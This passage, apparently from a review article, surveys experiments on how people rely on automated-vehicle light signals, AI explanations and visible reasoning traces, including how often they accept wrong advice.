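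In the final questionnaire, 16 of the 18 participants said that the car had behaved as expected, including seven of the nine who had seen it contradict its own symbol. Nobody mentioned a mistake to the experimenter. Holländer and colleagues suggest that trust recovered quickly either because people adjust it promptly as the display fails and works again, or because they overtrust the display and disregard the failure. A display that has just failed once in nine crossings hardly deserves its old rating, which favours the second explanation. But people gave their ratings straight after each crossing, so they may have been judging that crossing rather than the car in general.

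### Nineteen correct signals, then a false one

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger experiment at the University of Leeds. Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each made 50 crossings in a nine-by-four-metre room with a street projected around them. They could walk freely and see their own bodies. A car came round a blind corner at 48 km/h, then either braked to a stop three metres away or drove past.

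A white light band around the car pulsed to signal that the car was going to yield. In each block of twelve crossings, the car yielded six times with the light on and twice with it off, and drove past four times with the light off. A lit car therefore always stopped, but an unlit car might stop or drive past, as the consent form explained. The light came on one second before the car began to brake for half the participants, and one second after for the others.

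On the 37th crossing, the light came on but the car did not brake. By then each participant had met 19 cars with the light on, including one in practice, and all had yielded. The false signal appeared when the car was 38 metres and less than three seconds away. The same thing happened on the 50th and last crossing.

The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding, though the results for the full sample were generally the same. Of the remaining 53, 19 were on the road when the car went past after the first false signal. This wrong acceptance rate of 36% is based on where people were standing or walking rather than on a questionnaire. Some of the 19 were more than a metre into the road, far enough for the car to hit them. Others had set off but stepped back in time, so more than 19 people had acted on the light. Unlit cars had already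 driven past each of the 53 people twelve times, and someone was on the road in only four of those 636 passes, though the exclusions lower this figure somewhat.

In ordinary crossings, people entered the road sooner when the light was on, and soonest when it came on before the car braked. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the people who had seen the early light to be more vulnerable to a false one, but the first failure caught 10 of 28 in that group and 9 of 25 in the late-light group. The second figure is surprising because, apart from one practice crossing, the late-light group had only seen the light on a car that was already slowing, and this car was not slowing. The difference was hard to see, though, because one second of braking reduced the car's speed by only about a fifth.

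On the second false signal, nobody in the early-light group was on the road, compared with five of 25 in the late-light group. The difference was significant (p = .019) and the opposite of what was predicted. Kaleefathullah (2020) adds in *External Human-Machine Interfaces can fail!*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, that all five had also been in the car's path the first time. The researchers speculate that the early-light group had learned to pause after the light and check that the car was slowing. The late-light group had less time to do this and still benefit from the signal. But both groups entered the road later after the first failure than before it, so the late-light group had also learned some caution. The experiment needs repeating because the difference comes from only five people.

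After every crossing, participants rated their trust in the car's behaviour and appearance from 1 to 10. These averages, calculated from the thesis, cover only crossings with the light on:

| | Block before first false signal | First false signal | Block after it | Second false signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light before braking | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Light after braking | 7.4 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 |

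Most of the trust came back as soon as the light worked again. The remaining loss was significant for the early-light group and just missed significance for the other group (p = .057). Even after the failure, both groups trusted a yielding car more when its light was on than when it was off.

Reliance changed more than these ratings suggest. The number of people on the road fell from 19 at the first false signal to five at the second. Someone can trust a light that has been right 19 times in 20 and still not rely on it enough to step in front of a car.

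Nobody stepped out in the experiment by Holländer and colleagues, but this may be chance. The two kinds of mismatch alternated between participants, so only four or five people saw the green figure on a car that kept going. Even if 36% of pedestrians would walk in that situation, there is about a one in nine chance that none in a group of five would.

### How people stop checking

When a signal has always been right, checking it seems pointless. A car that has just begun to brake looks much like one that has not, so a careful pedestrian has to wait a moment after the light comes on to see whether the car is slowing. When the light works, the wait only confirms the signal, and someone who skips it crosses sooner without coming to harm. People may not realise that they have stopped checking the car, because watching the light leads to much the same behaviour as watching the car until the light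 is wrong.

The Leeds results fit this account but do not establish it. Over the first three blocks, people entered the road earlier and reported slightly less risk, as they would if they were checking less. But the researchers had told them at the start that a lit car was yielding, so some may have relied on the light from the first crossing. To separate the effect of experience from that of instruction, the experiment would have needed a group that saw the false signal early on. The light was also unusually conspicuous, because the researchers had made it brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked it. They warn that untrained pedestrians might not notice such a light in real traffic.

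Nineteen correct signals may seem like stronger evidence than they are. If a light failed 15% of the time, about one person in 20 would still see it work 19 times in a row. Rarer failures are almost impossible to detect from experience. If a light failed once in 10,000 signals, someone who met ten lit cars a day would wait nearly three years, on average, to see a failure, and could have stopped looking at the car by then.

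### The light against the car's motion

Much of the earlier research suggests that pedestrians don't rely heavily on such signals. *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022) reviews studies in which people decided mostly by how a vehicle moved. In one of these, by Dey and colleagues (2020), pedestrians met an automated car with a light display at a crossing without traffic signals, and they went mainly by the car's motion when the light contradicted it. A field study by Clamann and colleagues (2017) found that a display made no difference to people's willingness to cross. The review also includes a contrary result from Lee and colleagues (2021), in which participants were less careful in front of a vehicle with a text display.

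The Leeds participants also said they relied on the vehicle's motion. According to Kaleefathullah, they afterwards rated the importance of each cue on a scale from 1 to 5, giving speed 4.72, braking 4.50, distance 4.14 and the light band 4.05. They had seen two false signals by then, which may have changed their view of what mattered.

Lau and colleagues varied light and motion separately in an online study. The 149 participants watched short videos of a small car or a bus coming towards them in a shared space, where no signs show who goes first. The vehicle either braked or held a steady 30 km/h. It had no light, a steady light that meant it was driving itself, or a light that began to pulse, which meant it was yielding. The pulsing light appeared as often on vehicles that kept going as on those that braked. Each video stopped with the vehicle 11 metres away, and participants then rated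 their willingness to cross in front of it from 1 to 7.

| Willingness to cross | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Car keeps going | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
| Bus brakes | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |
| Bus keeps going | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |

People used both cues, and the effects were additive. Braking made them about two points more willing to cross in front of the car, whether or not the light was pulsing. Compared with no light, the pulsing light added 1.8 points when it was true and 1.7 when it was false. Like display A in the first section, the light raised willingness without improving discrimination, which it could hardly have improved because it pulsed equally often on both kinds of vehicle. People took the light into account because the instructions had explained that it meant the car was yielding.

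The false signal also made the vehicle's behaviour seem safer. Lau and colleagues report an average safety rating of 3.58 out of 7 for a car that kept going with its light pulsing, and 2.37 for the same car without a light. The car was 1.3 seconds away when the video stopped.

The viewers did not actually have to cross, and a willingness of about 3.5 is below the middle of the scale, so many of them would probably have stayed on the kerb. But the experiment may understate the light's influence, because the researchers excluded 29 people who had little but the light to go by: they had not noticed, or were not sure they had noticed, any change in how the vehicles moved.

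Both bodies of evidence can be right if the vehicle's motion decides most crossings and the light sways people who are still unsure. At Leeds, 34 of 53 people stayed off the road at the first false signal, even though the bright light had never failed them before. Only a minority entered the road, but that mistake can kill. Lau and colleagues suggest that these people respond to whatever is most conspicuous. A pulsing light catches the eye, and a pedestrian who has to decide quickly in busy traffic may act on it without weighing other cues.

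A display can mislead people without any malfunction. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that when a car signals that it is yielding to one pedestrian, another standing closer may think the signal is meant for them. They recommend teaching people about this, but the teaching would have to cover many designs. *The Effectiveness of eHMI Displays on Pedestrian–Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Mixed-Traffic Environments* puts the number of proposed external displays at more than 70. In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, pedestrians trusted a vehicle more overall when its display was human-like than when it resembled conventional road signals, although a display's style does not affect whether the car will stop.

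## Do explanations lead people to accept wrong advice?

Explanations often lead people to accept wrong advice, but the effect is usually small, and it can reverse when an explanation makes a mistake easy to find. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people solve puzzles, judge reviews or answer factual questions with an AI's advice on the screen. Researchers include wrong advice on purpose, so these experiments, unlike the filmed rides, measure how often people accept it.

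### The standard experiment

In the basic design, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer with or without an explanation, and then answers again. If she switches to the AI's answer, the advice probably changed her mind. Comparing the group that saw explanations with the group that didn't shows the effect of the explanation.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people the AI's advice first and the explanation afterwards. Twenty-seven people solved up to 16 visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI's answer. People got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the advice, and 48.8% after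 seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed with the advice (from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve.

Many experiments skip the first step and have people decide only once, with the advice already in view. This is closer to how people use a chat agent. But someone who agrees with the AI might have reached the same answer without it, so only the difference between conditions is informative.

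### Highlighted reviews and logic questions

In the study that shaped the debate, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier studies had found explanations improved people's decisions only where the AI was much more accurate than they were. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with help, while the AI scored 87%, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores.

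Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online and kept those who passed a screening test, about 100 in each condition. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly, and unaided people had scored 87% on beer and 85% on books in pilot tests. The third task was 20 logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI scored 65% on these and people scored 67%.

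The comparison group saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For logic questions, it was an argument of one or two sentences from a test-preparation book. The book had no arguments for wrong answers, so one of the researchers wrote them in the same style. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and they earned more money for accurate answers.

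People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On beer reviews, average accuracy was 89% when people saw the confidence score and 88% when they also saw highlights. These averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Like display A in the first section, the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct.

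On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less. The results for wrong advice also rest on few examples. An AI that gets 84% of 50 reviews right gets only eight wrong, and everyone who did the same task saw the same eight. The comparison group also saw the AI's confidence scores, and a low score is itself a warning. The experiment therefore shows that explanations add little to a confidence score, but not how they compare with advice alone.

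### Explanations from a chat agent

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the supporting details that chat agents usually give without being asked. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people still agreed with it in nine, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7.

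Participants said that fuller explanations made them more willing to rely on an answer, while contradictions made them less willing. In one contradictory response, ChatGPT stated that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that both cities had hosted them twice. Sources helped people catch mistakes. In seven of the 11 cases where people avoided a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the error only after checking the sources.

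The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, which they preregistered by publishing their analysis plan in advance. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions and saw one response to each from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this and got no feedback. Half of all the answers came with an explanation and half with three clickable sources, in every combination. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why Theta's answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

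Kim and colleagues report the acceptance rates below, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates using the formulas in the first section.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

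The negative d′ in the first row means that people found the wrong answers more believable than the right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly.

When answers came without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points (p = .002), multiplying the odds of acceptance by about 1.8. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points without sources and 8.7 points with sources. The smaller rise could easily be chance, but the average of the two, 6.7 points, is nearly three times its standard error if each answer counts as independent. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed, while c, which is lower when people accept answers more readily, fell by about 0.25 in both comparisons. The explanations therefore mainly made people more willing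 to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

Explanations also made people less interested in asking follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of people wanted to ask one if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. This may not have hurt their accuracy much, since follow-up prompts in the think-aloud study had led people to correct only three of 47 answers.

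Sources on their own worked differently, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raising acceptance of right ones by six, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = .002). Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw the links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, and some participants said that just having them there made an answer more credible, so invented sources might mislead people in the same way as explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly reports that people who said they relied more on the AI used its explanations more, while those who used the underlying evidence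 more said they relied on the AI less.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). The researchers did not plan the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubtful.

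The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that some features make an answer easier to check, while others only make it look more authoritative or complete.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people overrely on AI when doing anything else isn't worth the effort. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance when checking it takes much less work than solving the problem.

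One study tested whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. If the exit was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Some invented times show why the drawn route should help. Suppose a person needs 180 seconds to solve a large maze and 20 seconds to follow a drawn route. She checks every route and solves the maze herself only when the route fails, which happens one time in five. This takes her 20 + 0.2 × 180 = 56 seconds per maze on average, instead of 180. If v is the time needed to check an explanation, s the time needed to solve the problem and a the AI's accuracy, checking first is quicker than working alone when

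v + (1 − a)s < s, or v < a × s.

Checking the AI's answer to the large maze saves time only if it takes less than 144 seconds. A list of directions ("left, left, up, right") that takes 150 seconds to trace would be slower than ignoring the AI. For a small maze that takes 15 seconds to solve, checking can save almost no time.

Accepting every answer is even quicker, but one in five will be wrong. Spending 56 seconds on checking gains her an average of a fifth of a cent if a correct answer pays one cent, and ten cents if it pays 50.

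The experiments, with 731 people in all, mostly supported this. Drawn routes made no clear difference on grids of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, although the researchers had expected them to help on the 25 × 25 grids. On 50 × 50 grids, where people without explanations relied heavily on the AI, drawn routes reduced overreliance but written directions did not. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents instead of one cent. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

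The written directions did not increase overreliance either, which counts against the idea that explanations always persuade. But the mazes favoured explanations because every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route, whereas a language model can produce an argument for a wrong answer with no obvious fault in it.

### A route and a list of weights

Fok and Weld both worked on the experiments with reviews and logic questions. Their later paper, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), makes the stricter claim that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Many explanations describe how the AI decided, which may not let a person do that.

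Suppose an AI predicts that a loan applicant will default and explains the prediction with a list of feature weights, the amounts that each fact about the applicant added to or subtracted from a risk score: missed payments +0.9, short employment +0.4, high income −0.6. The total is +0.7, and anything above zero counts as a predicted default. A loan officer can check the sum and the applicant's records, and she may agree that missed payments matter. But a second applicant with identical records would get an identical list and might repay the loan, so she can't tell from the list whether the prediction is right.

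A drawn route is different because a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is real. If the path does cross a wall, the AI's argument fails, but its exit could still be right, so the person has to solve the maze herself.

A route can be useful without being faithful, like the random highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagine. It would prove the answer even if the AI had guessed the exit and drawn the route afterwards. The list of weights, by contrast, may be perfectly faithful to the model and still be useless to the loan officer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can help people understand a system over time, or help engineers repair it, but they consider verification more important for a single decision.

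Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 earlier results. In 21 of them, the explanation did not allow people to verify the AI's advice, and people working with the AI did not outperform the better of the AI alone and people alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and people working with the AI outperformed both. The other three are unclear because people did just as well when they saw only the AI's advice and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were available, and they do not give a numerical test of what counts as verifiable.

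They also object to treating every acceptance of wrong advice as bad judgment. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, the person should normally defer to the AI, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. They prefer to ask whether people rely on whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Kim's participants are hard to judge by that standard, because nobody had told them that Theta was right only half the time.

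### Later experiments

If Fok and Weld are right, explanations that people cannot check should do little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created that situation by giving high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for them to solve. A post-hoc explanation arguing for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9% to 75.0%. It also raised acceptance of wrong answers, from about 53% to 58% as estimated from the accuracy figures. The rise was larger for right answers, but with 25 people in each group and eight problems each, this is weak evidence that the explanations helped people tell the difference.

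In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = .007) but did not significantly change the share of wrong advice that people corrected (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them, p = .515). However, the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling them apart.

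Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 20 people in each group. The best result for explanations came on LSAT questions, where explanations from GPT-5 raised acceptance of the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of its wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one from 27.5% to 47.5%. People who saw the explanations scored 72.5% overall, although the AI was right on only 60% of the questions. On the visual puzzles, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups narrowly missed significance (p = .055).

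Differences in how hard the explanations are to check could explain this contrast. Someone answering a logic question can compare the argument directly with the passage. Readers have to match a verbal account of a visual pattern, such as written directions through a maze, to the picture piece by piece.

But probably no one would have predicted the LSAT result. Bansal and colleagues had used the same kind of question, and Fok and Weld classified the written arguments in that study as explanations that do not allow verification. Cohen and colleagues reused Bansal's expert arguments, and people who read them corrected 36.2% of the AI's mistakes, fewer than people who read GPT-5's arguments. A theory that can classify similar arguments either way needs a measure that researchers can apply before they see the results. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes one, based on whether a justification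 helps people judge if an answer is correct. The LSAT result also needs repeating with larger groups. The article gives the same test statistic for corrected mistakes and overall accuracy, so one is probably an error.

### Averages across studies

Pooled results are less dramatic. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on classification tasks and found that explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone. On Bansal's beer reviews, where scores had a standard deviation of about five percentage points, that would be less than half a point. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed influential features, gave similar examples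 or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

Haag's analysis measures accuracy, so it cannot show how often people accepted wrong advice. One would expect a small average gain in accuracy if explanations simply made people more accepting of AIs that are usually right, but also if a few explanations were checkable and many were not.

Feedback may also matter, because it lets people learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 74 studies in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) and found that only ten had told participants the correct answers during the task. People who got explanations but no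 feedback did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who got both did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty interval for that estimate includes zero.

None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ten may have differed in other ways. Comparing results with the better party also doesn't show what the explanations contributed. Bansal's participants, who had both explanations and feedback, outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but so did those who saw only the AI's confidence. Outside the laboratory, a person who accepts a wrong answer may not find out for months, if at all. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, argues that researchers have largely neglected such realistic conditions.

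## Does showing an AI's reasoning or plan make people trust it more?

Showing an AI's reasoning usually makes people trust it slightly more. Two experiments tested this with more than 500 people each. In one, visible reasoning raised agreement with the AI by one to four percentage points, and in the other it raised trust by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. It's less clear whether people also accept more wrong answers, because only one small experiment counted accepted right and wrong answers separately. For agents that show a plan before they act, the evidence instead compares trust in faulty and sound plans, and people trusted the faulty plans as much as the sound ones.

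A reasoning trace often contains false starts, second thoughts and checks, unlike the one-sided arguments in the previous section. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, point out that traces are meant to improve the model's performance, not to persuade anyone. Signs of doubt in a trace might warn people when the AI is unsure, but a long and orderly trace can impress readers who don't understand it.

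### Hiring with information the AI lacks

Chen and colleagues asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5, and a hidden formula determined who should be hired. Participants studied ten past decisions, which the AI also had, to work out what mattered. They first judged each candidate without help, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Each correct decision earned 7.5 cents, but participants didn't learn during the task which decisions were correct.

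For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience, and the AI was the better judge. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which made them better judges than the AI. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Personality fit also counted most in the formula, where moving from 1 to 5 added 6 points to a candidate's score, compared with 4.8 for experience and 4 for education.

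One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". A second group read brief reasoning, and a third read a longer version in which three lines of reasoning led to the same recommendation. The reasoning came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was tidied up as in commercial chat agents, and appeared word by word.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when people and AI had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
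| Agreement when people also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from knowing personality fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Both versions of the reasoning raised agreement with the AI, although the effect of the brief version on the first 20 candidates just missed significance (p = .053). Chen and colleagues call this an increase in trust, but agreement measures reliance. They conclude that the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and neglect information the AI didn't have.

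The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is modest. When people had the extra rating, extensive reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by 4.4 percentage points, or less than one candidate in 20. It also reduced the accuracy they gained from the rating by 3.2 points, worth about five cents in pay over 20 decisions, which left about five-sixths of the gain. People in every group still agreed with the AI much less when they had the extra rating, which the AI lacked.

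Some of those 3.2 points may reflect people doing better in the first half of the experiment rather than worse in the second. The gain in accuracy is second-half accuracy minus first-half accuracy, so either change would shrink it. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half, when the AI was the better judge and following it made sense. Extensive reasoning raised agreement with the AI by two points in that half. If all of that extra agreement was with correct recommendations, it would account for up to two of the 3.2 points.

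Even so, the second half is a good test of unwarranted reliance. Participants knew that the reasoning could not take personality fit, the most important rating, into account, yet they followed the AI more often after reading it. The experiment can't show whether they had become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, because agreement counts both alike.

### Right and wrong answers to hard exam problems

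Palod and colleagues did count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately. In their exam-problem experiment, described in the previous section, each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Some groups saw the answer alone or with a one-sided explanation. Three more groups of 25 saw it with the model's raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, or a two-sided explanation that argued both for and against the answer.

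The acceptance rates below come from the article, and d′ and c are calculated from them using the formulas in the first section. For the one-sided explanation, the previous section used slightly different rates that the article also gives. The last column shows the share of responses in which people said the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Rated helpful |
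|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong answers. This result doesn't fit their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". If the trace had only made people more willing to accept any answer, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) would have stayed at 0.16. People who accepted 75% of right answers would then also have accepted about 70% of wrong ones, but they accepted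 54%.

The article defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Its own figures show that every kind of text lowered false trust, although the article states that traces and one-sided explanations increased it. The share was 47.3% with the answer alone, 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation.

However, the groups were too small to establish that traces help people spot errors. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so its standard error is roughly five percentage points, and the standard error of a difference between two rates is about seven. The trace could therefore have changed the rate of wrong acceptances by up to 14 points in either direction. The increase in d′, from 0.16 to 0.57, is about 1.6 times its standard error of 0.26, and the same ratio holds for the change in c, so both could be due to chance. These calculations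 also treat every judgment as independent, although each person made several, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. An experiment would need about three times as many people to have a good chance of confirming a difference in d′ of this size.

The two-sided explanation gave the lowest wrong acceptance rate, but the fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is only about one standard error. Like the imaginary display B in the first section, it raised d′ and left c almost unchanged, though its effect was far weaker. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which referees list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. One plausible reason it works is that the case against a wrong answer can be based on a real error.

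Palod and colleagues call the two-sided explanation the only condition that really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people again did just as well with the trace, judging 60.4% of answers correctly with either. Readers of the trace accepted more of the right answers but also more of the wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore preferable where acting on a wrong answer does more harm than ignoring a right one.

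People were more likely to accept an answer when they rated its trace helpful. When they called the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it, so these figures don't show that a convincing trace misleads people. Experiments that plant errors in the reasoning, such as that of Park and colleagues, are a better test of how critically people read it.

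The effect of a trace may also depend on prior knowledge. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those shown a trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those without one. Among people who said they already knew the solution, those shown a trace did worse, at 63.6% compared with 80.0%. These subgroups are even smaller, so the pattern is at most a reason for another experiment.

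### Higher trust without higher scores

A much larger experiment found that visible reasoning raised trust without improving accuracy. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions, alongside a chat agent that was right on five of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answers, some saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and some watched the full reasoning trace appear and then had to press a button to see the answer.

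| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Own estimate of that score (of 10) | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is sounder, because GPT-5 powered the chat agent in both groups. In this addition test, the summary raised trust by 0.22 points, about 0.3 standard deviations (p = .011), while scores stayed practically the same. We don't know how the extra trust affected what people did. They may have accepted more answers, both right and wrong, as with display A in the first section, or they may have enjoyed the summary and then ignored it.

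Scores fell by 0.72 questions in the group that saw the full trace, but the drop can't be attributed to the trace alone. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full trace, so the researchers used a different model for this group, the openly available gpt-oss-20b. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally well, so the models' first answers should be comparable. But participants could also question the AI about the problem for as long as they liked, and the smaller model may have been less helpful in conversation. The button is another difference between the groups.

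Fernandes and colleagues, who mainly studied overconfidence, found that seeing reasoning made people think more highly of the AI but not of their own work. In all three groups, people thought they had got about eight questions right. Despite a promised bonus for an accurate estimate, they overestimated their scores by 1.74 questions with answers only, 1.96 with summaries and 2.44 with full traces. The overestimate was largest with full traces because that group scored worse, not because they thought they had done better. People's confidence in individual answers also did not differ significantly between the groups.

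Participants described using the same text in different ways. With the full trace, 35% treated the AI as their main source of answers, and one reported having "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% worked out an answer first, then compared it with the AI's reasoning. About one in ten found the trace a burden, and some asked the AI to shorten it. With summaries, 28% relied mainly on the AI and 29% compared its reasoning with their own.

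None of the experiments suggests that people trust an AI more when it shows them more reasoning. Trust was almost the same whether people saw full traces or much shorter summaries. In the hiring experiment, agreement hardly differed between brief and extensive reasoning. This surprised Chen and colleagues because older research on persuasion had generally found longer arguments more convincing. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared ordinary traces for mathematical word problems with much longer ones written so that readers could follow and check each step. The 80 participants found the longer version more useful and easier to use, but they did not trust it more or judge the answers more accurately.

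Text presented as an AI's thinking can raise trust even if it contains no reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. The chatbot replied with brief advice. For five seconds before the advice appeared, one group saw a "thinking" panel that stressed the chatbot's expertise. For example, one person who felt guilty about neglecting their parents read that the chatbot aimed to rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The chatbot then advised setting aside regular time each week for calls or visits. A second group saw a panel that promised empathy, and a third saw no panel.

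The chatbot's advice was generated with the same prompt in all three groups. The panel's text came from a separate prompt, with instructions to describe the chatbot's values rather than its reply, so mentioning evidence in the panel didn't show that the chatbot had consulted any. Yet the score for "understanding and trust" was 71.6 out of 100 with the expert panel, compared with 61.7 without a panel (p = .033). The score with the empathetic panel was 65.4, but people found that chatbot warmer.

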